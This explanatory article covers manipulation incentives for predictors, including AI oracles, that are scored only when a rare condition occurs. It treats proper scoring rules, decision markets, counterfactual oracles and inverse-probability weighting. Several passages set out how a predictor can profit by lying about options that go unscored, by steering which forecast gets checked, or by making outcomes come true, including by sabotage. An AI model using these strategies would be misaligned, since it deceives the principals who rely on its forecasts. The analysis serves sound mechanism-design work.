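# Manipulation incentives in AI predictors that are scored only when a rare condition occurs

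## What does it mean to score a forecast only when a rare event occurs?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, and people usually judge it by waiting to see what happens. Some forecasts are never checked, because checking is expensive or because the situation they describe never comes about. Suppose a foundation asks an AI system how likely each of its funded projects is to succeed. Finding out whether a project succeeded takes an outside review, and the foundation can afford only a few. It therefore uses a random draw to give each project about a one-in-a-hundred chance of being reviewed, and scores the AI system only on the reviewed projects. The system receives no reward or penalty for its other forecasts.

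In this example the predictor is the AI system, though a predictor can also be a human expert or a trader. The principal is the foundation, which asks for the forecast, scores it and may act on it. The trigger is the event that must happen before a forecast is scored, and the trigger probability is the chance that it happens. A voided forecast is one whose trigger never occurs. The predictor gives a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome given that a stated condition holds. Here the condition is that the draw picks the project. Because a fair draw doesn't depend on a project's merits, the foundation can treat the same number as a forecast for projects that nobody will review.

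If a forecast has a one in a hundred chance of being checked, does the predictor still do best by giving its true estimate? Could it do better by interfering with the draw or the project?

### Audits, choices and hidden answers

Social scientists have run an audit of this kind on a large scale. SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, collected forecasts of whether published findings would hold up when other researchers tested them again on new data. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to forecast about 3,000 claims and replicate about 5% of the programme's claims. The forecasts were meant to provide information about thousands of claims without paying for thousands of replications. In a call for participants, *You are invited to join Replication Markets*, Dreber (2019) promised that an independent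 team would randomly choose about 200 claims for testing. SCORE had sampled claims from 3,900 papers and attempted replications for 164 by the programme's end, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

The trigger can also be a choice. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. An expert can tell the company how likely each investment is to make a profit, but the company will see the result only of the investment it makes. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues) describes a real case, in which 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 experiments would replicate. The researchers then repeated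 the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two more picked at random. They did not repeat the other 15, so the forecasts on those could not be checked against a result. This was a decision market, a set of conditional prediction markets whose prices guide a choice between options. Unlike in the foundation's lottery, the forecasts helped determine which forecasts would be scored.

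In the remaining form, the AI is scored only when nobody sees its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a question-answering AI of this kind, called the counterfactual oracle. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, an automatic system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, then later checks and scores it. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the AI gets no reward. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* equates this design with picking training examples at random. The design therefore closely resembles the audit, but adds the rule that nobody may read a forecast that will be scored.

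### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the observed outcome into a reward. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, writing in 1950, with the first attempt to devise a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. For a yes-or-no outcome, write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not, and let r be the reported probability. The Brier score is then

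−(r − y)².

A perfect forecast earns 0 and a fully confident wrong one earns −1. A report of 0.8 earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel drop the minus sign and treat the score as a penalty, while Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure. Neither convention changes which report is best.

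The predictor must report before y is revealed, so its incentives depend on its expected score, the average over the two outcomes weighted by its own probabilities. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief always gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a flat payment of $5, which is proper but not strictly proper because the predictor earns $5 whatever it reports.

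Sensible-looking rules can fail even the weaker test. Suppose a rule gives the predictor a score equal to the probability it reported for the outcome that occurred, which is r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. If the predictor's actual estimate is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 1 gives 0.7. The rule rewards exaggeration, which is also why Gneiting and Raftery reject its counterpart for continuous quantities.

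The Brier score passes the stricter test, and a few lines of algebra show why. A predictor who believes the event has probability p and reports r expects

p × [−(1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [−r²]

= −p + 2pr − r²

= −(p − r)² − p(1 − p).

The term −(p − r)² is the penalty for misreporting. The penalty is zero when r = p and grows with the square of the distance between the report and the belief. The term −p(1 − p) does not depend on r. It is the expected loss from uncertainty, which even an honest predictor incurs. This loss is zero if the predictor is sure and largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Waghmare and Ziegel call the general versions of these quantities the divergence and the entropy, and every strictly proper rule has both.

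In a public competition for automated forecasts of replication, the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* used a Brier penalty of 0.25 as the baseline, because a program that answers 0.5 to every question gets exactly that penalty whatever happens. None of the ten teams in the first round beat the baseline, but all fifteen teams in the second round did.

A forecast is honest here if it reports what the predictor believes. (For an AI system, "belief" can mean the probability it would use to choose between bets.) An honest forecast can still be badly wrong. If a predictor sincerely believes 0.7 about a class of projects of which 40% succeed, its average score will be −(0.7 − 0.4)² − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.33, while a better-informed predictor that believes 0.4 would average −0.24. *The Duality of Entropy/Extropy, and Completion of the Kullback Information Complex*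 even holds that no probability forecast can be "wrong", since it only expresses an uncertain opinion, though its quality can still be measured against what happened. The forecasts in the competition's last round were inaccurate without being dishonest. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the claims in which the programs had most confidence replicated much less often than forecast. This is probably partly because the teams could learn from earlier rounds, in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, while the rate in the new batch was 46%.

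A strictly proper rule gives the predictor a reason to pass on what it believes. It cannot supply knowledge that the predictor lacks.

### Adding the trigger

Now let the principal score the forecast only if the trigger occurs, and count a voided forecast as zero. Let q be the trigger probability, and let p be the probability that the predictor gives to the outcome supposing that the trigger occurs. The expected score is

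**q × [−(p − r)² − p(1 − p)].**

If neither q nor p depends on the report, honesty is optimal for any q above zero, however small. An honest report beats any other report r by q(p − r)². Honesty is also optimal under every other strictly proper rule because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change which report is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this result for their oracle. They multiply a proper score by a variable that is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, and conclude that the oracle will report its expectation for the case in which nobody reads the answer.

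For the foundation's lottery, take a project that the predictor thinks has a 0.7 chance of success, with q = 0.01.

| Report | Expected score if a review is certain | Expected score with a 1% chance of review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.0025 |
| 0.7 (honest) | −0.21 | −0.0021 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.0025 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −0.0030 |

The reports are in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between their scores are a hundred times smaller in the last one. This matters more than the theorem suggests. If one unit of score is worth $1,000, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 costs the predictor 40 cents on average. Learning for certain how the project will end would gain it $2.10, so it will not spend more than that on research. Chen and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that experts already have their beliefs and spend nothing to improve them. A principal can restore the original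 stakes by dividing each score by q, which here means multiplying it by 100. This is called inverse-probability weighting, and Holzmeister and colleagues scaled their traders' payoffs this way.

### Four ways the argument can fail

The predictor's report may change q, the probability that the forecast is scored. In the lottery, the draw does not depend on the forecast. Suppose instead that the foundation funds a project only if its forecast is at least 0.5, and reviews every project it funds. A predictor who believes 0.7 expects a score of −0.21 from an honest report. If it reports 0.4, the foundation drops the project, the forecast is void, and the predictor gets zero instead. Brier scores are never above zero here, so the predictor has an incentive to avoid being scored. Adding 1 to every score reverses the incentive. A predictor who believes 0.3 can then report 0.5, get the project funded,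 and expect 0.75, while an honest report would get zero. If q were fixed, adding the constant would not change the best report.

The reported forecast may also change p. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on scoring rules assumes that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event, an assumption McCarthy made explicit in 1956. A prediction that changes the outcome it is about is called a performative prediction. One of their examples is a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, after which cases do not rise. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome more likely. Suppose a published forecast of 0.95 attracts enough money and talent to a project to raise its real chance of success from 0.7 to 0.95. The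 predictor's expected score, given a review, then rises from −0.21 to −0.0475, because influencing the outcome has reduced a loss from uncertainty that the predictor could not otherwise avoid.

A different problem arises when the trigger is correlated with information that the predictor does not have. Suppose that 70% of the foundation's projects succeed, but staff order reviews after complaints that the predictor never sees, and only 20% of the projects with complaints succeed. Once the predictor has learned this pattern from its scores, its honest conditional forecast is 0.2, because p in the formula is always the probability given the trigger. The predictor still has an incentive to be honest, but the principal will misread the forecast if it takes 0.2 as the chance that an ordinary project succeeds. This error is selection bias, and even a well-designed audit can produce it. In the last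 round of the replication competition, the teams forecast 46 claims, but the organisers could score only the 41 with completed replications. If findings that are hard to retest also tend to be less reliable, those 41 are not a representative sample of the 46.

Finally, the predictor may care about something besides this expected score. Chen and colleagues assume that experts have no stake in which option the principal picks, are risk-neutral, and think only about the current forecast. A real predictor may violate any of these assumptions. An expert with shares in a solar company has a stake in the choice. A cautious expert may prefer to report 0.5, which scores −0.25 for certain, rather than 0.7, which scores −0.09 or −0.49. A trader who can bet more than once may post a false forecast early, wait for others to follow it, and profit from the correction. A small q makes all these motives stronger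 relative to the expected score. In the lottery above, if a project leader offered the predictor one dollar to forecast 0.9, the dollar would exceed the expected loss from misreporting.

### Three kinds of manipulation

These failures open the way to three kinds of manipulation, which differ in what the predictor changes.

Misreporting on unscored options means giving a false forecast about an option that has no chance of being tried. Since q is zero for that option, every report gets the same score and lying carries no penalty. Boeken and colleagues similarly distinguish forecasts that are correct for conditions that can occur from forecasts that are correct for conditions that cannot. Outcomes can reveal errors only in forecasts about conditions that occur, but a principal choosing between options needs both kinds of forecast to be correct.

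A predictor steers the condition when it changes which forecasts are scored. The predictor that reported 0.4 to get a project cancelled did this through its report. A predictor that can also act in other ways might tamper with the draw.

A predictor steers the outcome when it changes what happens once the condition holds. The forecast of 0.95 did this by bringing in the money needed to make it true. A predictor could also make its forecast come true by sabotaging a project it had predicted would fail.

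These kinds of manipulation can work together. A falsely low forecast can keep people from trying a good option, so nobody learns that the forecast was false. Steering the outcome is also hard to catch, because it need not involve a false statement. The 0.95 forecast was accurate by the time anyone could check it, so a principal who looked only at the predictor's record would count it as a success.

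## Why can cancelling the bets on rejected options reward false forecasts?

If a foundation funds only projects with favorable forecasts and reviews only the projects it funds, the predictor can influence whether anyone checks its forecast. Decision markets give forecasters the same influence on a larger scale. The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea of these markets on 25 April 1996, according to his *My Best Idea* (2026), and published an article about it in 1999. He argued that speculative markets pool scattered information well, so a decision-maker could run one market for each option and compare the prices.

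### Hanson's design

The markets trade conditional bets. *Policy Markets* gives the example of a bet that the United States will go to war, called off if Clinton does not win the election. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if war comes, and buyers get their money back if Clinton loses. A trader who gives war a 0.3 chance under Clinton gains on average by buying below 30 cents or selling above it. The chance of a Clinton victory, q in the previous section's formula, affects only how often the bet counts, and an ordinary trader cannot change it. The price should therefore settle near the traders' forecast of war if Clinton wins. A matching market, called off if Clinton wins, gives the forecast if Clinton loses.

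Other uses could give traders more influence over the decision. Hanson's *Decision Markets* (1999) suggested that markets could estimate the expected crime rate under gun control. *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* proposes a separate market in each company's shares, with trades cancelled unless the chief executive leaves within a year. FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* reports that nobody ever built that market and describes FutureSearch's attempt to answer the same question with AI forecasts. If a board dismissed its chief executive because of the price in such a market, a trader who moved the price would also change q.

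Chen and colleagues point out that Hanson proposed decision markets without analysing these incentives. They study a strict version, in which the principal always takes the option with the best final forecast and cancels the bets on all the others. Traders have less power over q if the principal treats prices as one piece of advice among several. Hanson did discuss another weakness from the start, which he describes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Prices can mislead if new information reaches the decision-maker after traders have set them. The problem in the strict version occurs even without new information.

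### A trader who earns nothing by telling the truth

In the kind of market that Chen and colleagues analyse, traders take turns revising a public forecast for each option. A trader's pay is the score of the new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced. The authors use the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals one plus twice the Brier score and so gives the same incentives. A trader who believes p and moves a forecast from r₀ to r₁ expects to earn

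2(p − r₀)² − 2(p − r₁)².

The first term rewards the trader for the error removed, and the second subtracts the error that remains.

In their example, the company is choosing between solar and wind energy. One last trader has yet to trade, after which the company will invest in whichever option has the higher forecast.

| | Current forecast of a profit | Last trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
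| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The trader agrees with the market about wind, so the trader can improve only the solar forecast. An honest trader lowers it to 1/3. Wind now has the higher forecast, so the company invests in wind and the organiser cancels all bets on solar. The trader receives nothing for correcting the solar forecast, and nothing for wind because that forecast did not change.

Suppose the trader also lowers the wind forecast to zero. Solar now leads by 1/3 to 0, so the company invests in solar and the organiser cancels the bets on wind, including the false one. If solar makes a profit, the trader's forecast scores 1/9 and the old forecast 7/9, so the trader loses 2/3. If solar makes a loss, the scores swap and the trader gains 2/3. The trader gives a profit a chance of 1/3, and so expects

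1/3 × (−2/3) + 2/3 × (2/3) = 2/9.

The company chooses solar, which the trader thinks has a 1/3 chance of making a profit, over wind, which the trader thinks has a 2/5 chance. It would also have chosen solar without this trader, because of the mistaken forecast of 2/3. The organiser has paid for a real correction to the solar forecast, but the trader's lie about wind has stopped that correction from improving the decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) finds more generally that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may still profit by causing the principal to pick a worse option.

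### Steering towards the easier question

A single predictor has no earlier forecast to correct, but can still gain by lying. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010, and Boeken and colleagues give a version that uses the Brier score. Suppose a foundation will fund whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The predictor knows that project A's true chance is 0.5 and project B's is 0.25.

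If the predictor honestly reports 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, the foundation funds A, and the expected score is −0.5 × 0.5² − 0.5 × 0.5² = −0.25. If the predictor instead reports 0.2 for A and still reports 0.25 for B, the foundation funds B, and the expected score is −0.25 × 0.75² − 0.75 × 0.25², or about −0.19. The false report raises the predictor's expected score by about 0.06 and halves the foundation's chance of success.

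The predictor gains by reducing its expected loss from uncertainty, p(1 − p), which no report can change when there is only one question. Here the report determines which question is scored, and B is easier because its failure is fairly predictable. Boeken and colleagues compare this to traffic forecasting. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, send all the drivers to the more predictable Route B, and avoid any penalty for the false announcement.

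A little algebra shows when the temptation exists. If the better option has chance p₁ and the worse one p₂, the difference between their uncertainty losses is

p₁(1 − p₁) − p₂(1 − p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − p₁ − p₂).

This is positive exactly when the two chances add up to less than one. A predictor scored this way is therefore least trustworthy when most of the options are unlikely to succeed, as in speculative research. If one project has a 0.6 chance of success and another has a 0.01 chance, the predictor expects a score of −0.24 if it forecasts honestly, but about −0.01 if it gets the foundation to fund the project that will almost certainly fail.

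The Brier score creates this incentive because it treats success and failure alike, so confidence in failure earns as much as confidence in success. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), Othman and Sandholm proved that when the principal always takes the option with the highest forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can make honesty optimal while giving the predictor a strict reason to be accurate about the chosen option. A single predictor's payment can avoid this problem if it also rises with the principal's success.

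### What no payment can achieve

More generally, Othman and Sandholm proved that if the forecasts fully determine the principal's choice, no scoring rule, even an asymmetric one, is strictly proper for the whole set of forecasts.

Suppose two predictors both think that A has a 0.5 chance of success, but one gives B a 0.25 chance and the other gives it 0.1. The foundation will fund A whichever report it receives. Of these two reports, a strictly proper payment would have to give the first predictor a higher expected payment for reporting 0.25 for B, and the second a higher expected payment for reporting 0.1. But the foundation will observe only A's outcome, and the predictors agree about A, so each report has the same expected payment for both of them. No payment can therefore satisfy both requirements.

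The proof assumes that the principal follows the forecasts without randomizing and sees only the chosen option's outcome. If another funder took up B and published the result, the foundation could pay for accuracy on B as well, and the contradiction would disappear. The proof also requires payments to be strictly proper, so it does not exclude a flat fee, which is proper but not strictly proper. The theorem rules out a positive incentive for honesty about rejected options, whereas the Brier example shows that an ordinary scoring rule can reward a lie.

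Choosing partly at random is not enough to avoid this result. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extended it to any decision rule under which a predictor can change the forecast for an option that has no chance of being chosen without changing any option's probability of being chosen. For example, if a principal tosses a coin between the two best of three options, the predictor can usually change the forecast for the worst option without affecting those probabilities. A decision rule with full support avoids the problem because it gives every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. Chen and colleagues found a narrow exception to this requirement for a single predictor, in which the rule may exclude an option at certain isolated forecasts if arbitrarily close forecasts give every option a chance. They doubted that the exception would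 be useful in practice.

All these results assume a predictor who does not care which option wins. Honesty is harder to secure from one who does. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) considers an expert with a private stake in whether the principal takes an action, such as shares in a solar company. Suppose that, whatever the expert believes, the stake could be either of two sizes, however close together. If the principal asks only for beliefs and wants exact honesty to be optimal in every case, it must take the action with the same probability whatever the expert forecasts, which makes the forecast useless for the decision. A principal who knows the expert's preference can do better by paying compensation that offsets it.

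### False forecasts about the chosen option

In the example of projects A and B, the predictor gives a false forecast only for the rejected project. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct (right for any option the principal might choose after hearing it) but not counterfactually correct. A foundation that checked the predictor's record would find no errors, since projects like B would succeed a quarter of the time, as forecast.

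Under other decision rules, the predictor gets its best expected score by giving a false forecast for the chosen option too. For example, a cautious foundation might prefer A by default and switch to B only if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4. The true chances are still 0.5 and 0.25. Reporting 0.4 for both gets B funded, for an expected score of −0.25 × 0.6² − 0.75 × 0.4² = −0.21. The forecast for B is badly wrong, but this score is better than the −0.25 expected from an honest forecast for A, which would get A funded.

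Now suppose the foundation follows this rule only two-thirds of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin to choose between the projects. Each project then has at least a one-in-six chance of funding, but cancelling the bets on the rejected project still rewards false forecasts.

| Foundation's behaviour | Honest report (0.5 and 0.25) | False report (0.4 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | −0.25 | −0.21 |
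| Tosses a coin one-third of the time | −0.24 | −0.22 |

Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their theorem covers any ordinary scoring rule under which some false answer to an easy question earns more on average than the best answer to a hard question, but less than the right answer to the easy one. For any such scoring rule, there is a decision rule under which observationally correct forecasts do not earn the highest expected score. The Brier score meets the condition, since a forecast of 0.4 for project B averages −0.21, which is between the best possible averages of −0.25 for A and −0.19 for B. The theorem holds even if the forecast has no influence on how any option turns out, because the predictor gains only by changing which option the principal chooses.

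This explains why the theorem covers some random choices. Full support keeps every option's chance above zero, but the predictor can still change that chance. In the coin-tossing example, the false report raises the chance that the foundation funds B from one in six to five in six. The predictor gains more from facing the easier question than it loses by answering it wrongly and occasionally being checked on A. An ordinary scoring rule doesn't adjust for this shift, though inverse-probability weighting can correct for it.

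Boeken and colleagues show that no ordinary scoring rule of this kind is safe for every way a principal might respond to forecasts. Their proof uses a contrived decision rule that favours the easy option only if the predictor makes one particular false forecast about it. Not every decision rule rewards lying, however. If the principal tosses a coin without looking at the forecasts, q stays fixed and ordinary scoring works. Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result, by contrast, applies to any payment when the principal chooses deterministically.

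### Would other traders correct the lie?

Other traders in the market are a partial safeguard, because a false price gives them a chance to profit. If the trader in the solar and wind example lowered the price for wind to zero, a later trader could restore it to 2/5, get the company to invest in wind, and expect to earn 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32 for the improvement. The first trader would expect to lose the same amount.

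But the trader can choose a false forecast that nobody can profit from correcting. Suppose the trader lowers solar only to 0.41 and leaves wind at 0.40. The company invests in solar, and the trader expects to earn about 0.21, nearly as much as before. If a later trader lowers solar to its honest value of 1/3, wind moves ahead, so the organiser cancels the solar bets and the correction earns nothing. Correcting a forecast that is too low can earn money by bringing the option back into contention, whereas correcting one that is too high can remove the option from contention and so cancel the payment.

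Othman and Sandholm's own market example, as Chen and Kash retell it, uses a lie of this kind. It can be restated with a broadcaster choosing between two television shows. A trader believes that show X has a 0.8 chance of success and show Y a 0.75 chance, while the market has them at 0.8 and 0.3. Correcting Y to 0.75 earns the trader nothing, because the broadcaster still picks X. Raising Y to 0.81 makes the broadcaster pick Y and earns an expected 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20, under the example's scoring rule. (Chen and Kash give about 0.15.) They call the manipulation "safe" because the trader loses nothing if the broadcaster picks X anyway. A later trader with the same beliefs earns nothing by restoring 0.75, so the market can get stuck at 0.81.

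A single predictor with these beliefs and an ordinary Brier score would have no reason to steer the broadcaster away from X, since the two chances add up to more than one. Such a predictor prefers the option that is easiest to forecast, but a market pays traders for improving on earlier forecasts, so a trader prefers the option that earlier traders forecast worst. This is why payments that work for a single predictor can fail in a market. Othman and Sandholm showed that every scoring rule allows similar manipulation in a market where the principal takes the option with the highest forecast. A small lie is enough when the options are close, which may happen often. FutureSearch found that its forecasts for dismissing a chief executive and for the status quo differed only slightly relative to the uncertainty.

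Chen and Kash describe one condition under which the reply succeeds completely. If traders are sure that the final prices will be right whatever they do, they treat the principal's choice as fixed and do not expect to change q, so an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal again. They must be almost certain of this, however, because a trader who tells a safe lie loses nothing if others correct it and gains if they do not.

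Chen and Kash note that disagreement can also get a stuck market moving. If the current forecasts are 0.8 for X and 0.81 for Y, a trader who believes 0.79 for X and 0.74 for Y has a reason to change at least one forecast. But if this trader is the last, a false report can earn more than an honest one. Reporting both beliefs truthfully puts X on air and earns an expected 0.0001, while lowering X to 0.73 and Y to 0.74 keeps Y on air and earns an expected 0.0049.

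The last trader matters because nobody can reverse that trader's report before the principal acts on it. Even if earlier traders have brought every price to its correct value, the last one can still move the choice to an option where a profit remains. Traders who foresee this have no reason to trust the final prices, and that trust would have kept them honest. A principal could try to hide the closing time, but a trader who thinks no one is likely to follow has much the same incentive.

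## How does choosing at random make honest forecasts pay, and at what cost?

The last trader in a decision market can profit from a lie because the lie determines which bets count. A principal can remove that profit by giving every option some chance of being chosen and paying more for forecasts about the options it is unlikely to choose. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proved that the random choice is necessary and that the right increase in payments is sufficient. Honesty is then optimal even when forecasts guide the decision, but payments become rare and large, and the principal must sometimes choose an option that is worse according to the forecasts.

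### Why every option needs a chance

A decision rule turns the market's final forecasts into the probability of choosing each option. Chen and colleagues require the rule and the payments together to ensure that, whatever the final forecasts turn out to be, a trader expects to be paid more for reporting exactly what they believe than for any other report. This requirement covers only the payment for the current forecast, so a trader who plans several moves ahead may still bluff.

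The proof extends the earlier argument about two predictors who disagree only about a project that nobody will fund. Suppose a foundation never funds the project with the lowest final forecast. Two traders disagree only about project C, and both expect it to finish last whatever they report. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both traders, so no payment formula can give each of them a strict reason to report their own belief.

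The same argument applies to any rule that gives some option zero chance after some set of final forecasts. A rule therefore passes the test only if it has full support, meaning it gives every option a positive chance whatever the final forecasts are. The narrow exception for a single predictor doesn't carry over to markets, because a trader's report may not be the final one. A principal can still make the favoured option as likely as it wants, short of certainty.

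### Dividing by the probability

Full support makes honest payments possible, and inverse-probability weighting provides them. The principal takes any strictly proper score and divides it by the probability of the option it chose. Let qᵢ be the probability of choosing option i, pᵢ the predictor's belief about that option and rᵢ its report. With the Brier score, the expected payment is the sum over all the options of

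qᵢ × (1/qᵢ) × [−(pᵢ − rᵢ)² − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

= −(pᵢ − rᵢ)² − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The qᵢ cancel, so the predictor expects the same total as if the principal had tried every option and scored every forecast. It therefore gains nothing by changing the principal's choice. Its report can affect only the penalty for misreporting, which is smallest when every rᵢ equals pᵢ.

The method also works in a market. In the solar and wind example, the last trader wanted to lower the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 but earned nothing for doing so, because the company then chose wind. With weighting, the trader expects to earn 2 × (1/3)², or about 0.22, for the correction, whichever option the company favours. If the trader also lowered the wind forecast from 2/5 to zero, they would expect to lose 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32 on that change, for a net loss of about 0.10.

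Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each student's exam. If students know that the assistant usually picks the first question, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the mark by that chance. Suppose the assistant grades question 1 with probability 0.9 and question 2 with probability 0.1, and a student's answers deserve 8 and 6 points. The student's mark will be either 8/0.9, about 8.9, or 6/0.1 = 60, and its average is 0.9 × 8/0.9 + 0.1 × 6/0.1 = 14, the total for the whole exam. The student has good reason to study for both questions, but no single student's mark is close to 14.

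Other payment formulas also pass the test, but Chen and colleagues show that they all share a structure. One part of the payment may depend on the forecast alone, while the part that depends on the outcome must be divided by the probability of choosing the option that was chosen. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) treats scoring for decisions as a special case of a broader theory of truthful reporting.

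### Why occasional random choices are not enough

Without weighting, a little randomness may not keep predictors honest, as the earlier coin-tossing example showed. The following calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how much randomness would be needed. Projects A and B again have success chances of 0.5 and 0.25. The foundation funds the project with the higher forecast with probability 1 − e and the other with probability e. It pays the predictor an ordinary Brier score on whichever project it funds.

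An honest predictor makes A the favourite. It expects −0.25 if the foundation funds A and −0.1875 if it funds B, for an average of

(1 − e)(−0.25) + e(−0.1875) = −0.25 + 0.0625e.

Now suppose the predictor reports 0.25 for B and just under 0.25 for A, which makes B the favourite. Its forecast for B is still correct, so it expects −0.1875 if the foundation funds B. If the foundation funds A, the predictor expects −0.25 − (0.5 − 0.25)² = −0.3125. The average is

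(1 − e)(−0.1875) + e(−0.3125) = −0.1875 − 0.125e.

The lie therefore gains 0.0625 − 0.1875e, which is positive whenever e is below one third.

| Chance of funding the less favoured project | Honest report, unweighted | False report, unweighted | Honest report, weighted | False report, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.249 | −0.189 | −0.4375 | −0.5 |
| 0.10 | −0.244 | −0.200 | −0.4375 | −0.5 |
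| 1/3 | −0.229 | −0.229 | −0.4375 | −0.5 |
| 0.50 | −0.219 | −0.250 | −0.4375 | −0.5 |

With weighting, the honest report scores −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375 and the false one scores −0.3125 − 0.1875 = −0.5. The honest report scores 0.0625 higher for every e above zero.

This particular lie stops beating honesty once e reaches one third, but a better lie works until e reaches about 0.38. The predictor can raise both forecasts to about 0.25 + 0.25e while keeping B just ahead, which makes its forecast for B a little wrong but its forecast for A less wrong. A foundation that relied on randomness alone would therefore have to fund the worse project in nearly two out of five decisions, and the forecasts would hardly guide its choice.

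*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger dynomight, describes a way to avoid unequal weights. The principal rolls a 20-sided die after the market closes. On any roll from 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the principal decides however it likes, which can include using the market prices. On a 20, the principal tosses a coin to choose between two options, and the bets on the chosen option count. The bets on each option therefore count one time in 40, whatever anyone forecasts. Since q is fixed, an ordinary proper score makes honesty optimal. In the example of projects A and B, honesty beats the lie by 0.0625/40, or about 0.0016. The principal can multiply every payment by 40 to restore the original stakes.

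Using a die loses information that weighting would use, because the principal pays nobody for forecasts about the decisions it makes deliberately. In return, the principal can make those decisions without calculating or announcing any probabilities. However, the die has to determine whether bets pay out as well as how the principal chooses. If the principal tossed a coin one time in 20 but also paid out on its deliberate decisions, the results would be those in the table's unweighted columns.

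### Rare payments are large payments

In the example, random choice lowers the foundation's expected chance of success by 0.25e, because in a fraction e of its decisions it funds a project with a 0.25 chance of success instead of one with a 0.5 chance. If a success is worth $1 million, setting e at 0.01 costs $2,500 per decision on average. A smaller e reduces this cost but makes the payments more extreme.

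At e = 0.01, the foundation multiplies the score on the less favoured project by 100. An honest predictor then receives about −0.25 in 99 decisions out of 100. In the other, it receives −6.25 if project B fails and −56.25 if B succeeds. These scores have a standard deviation of about 2.8, which is 45 times the 0.0625 that the predictor gains from honesty. The multiplier also lowers the worst possible Brier score from −1 to −100, so if one unit of score is worth $1,000, a predictor could owe $100,000 for a single mistake.

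The variance matters even if the predictor is a risk-neutral program, because it may have to learn from its scores. If it compared the average scores for the honest report and the lie, it would need about 24,500 tries of each before the gap of 0.0625 was twice its standard error. Only about 245 of the honest tries would involve the less favoured project, and those few would have the most influence on the average. At e = 0.1, about 2,200 tries of each would be enough. A better learning method might need fewer, but weighting the scores does not provide data on outcomes that nobody observed.

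A principal that pays for improvements in a market faces the same problem. Chen and colleagues show that if the decision rule can bring some option's probability arbitrarily close to zero, the principal's worst-case loss has no upper limit. A principal with a fixed budget can stay within it by giving each option a probability of at least the largest unweighted payment it might owe on that option, divided by the budget.

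Suppose a principal has ten options, might owe up to $1,000 on each before weighting, and has a budget of $50,000. Each option needs a probability of at least 1,000/50,000 = 2%, for a total of 20%. The principal can give the other 80% to its favourite, which it then chooses 82% of the time. With a budget of $10,000, it would have to choose each option with probability 10%, ignoring the forecasts. With a smaller budget, no decision rule would keep the possible payments within it. Under this method, the expected payment to traders does not depend on the decision rule, so a principal that cares only about averages should give its favourite as much probability as the budget allows.

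Some options are too dangerous to try even rarely. The expected harm from choosing at random is the probability of picking the bad option times the harm it would do, and weighting the score doesn't reduce that harm. One of dynomight's examples is a market on whether a nuclear launch would follow a NATO no-fly zone over Ukraine, and dynomight hopes that NATO will not make that decision at random. A principal could reduce the probability of choosing such an option to one in a million, but would then have to multiply the score by a million.

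### Keeping the promise

After the market closes, the principal has its forecasts and would usually do better to ignore the random draw. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who uses a decision market to choose between two software developers. For the payments to reward honest forecasts, the manager must sometimes hire the developer who is expected to be slower. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior" and think that decision markets will probably need a more credible design before anyone uses them.

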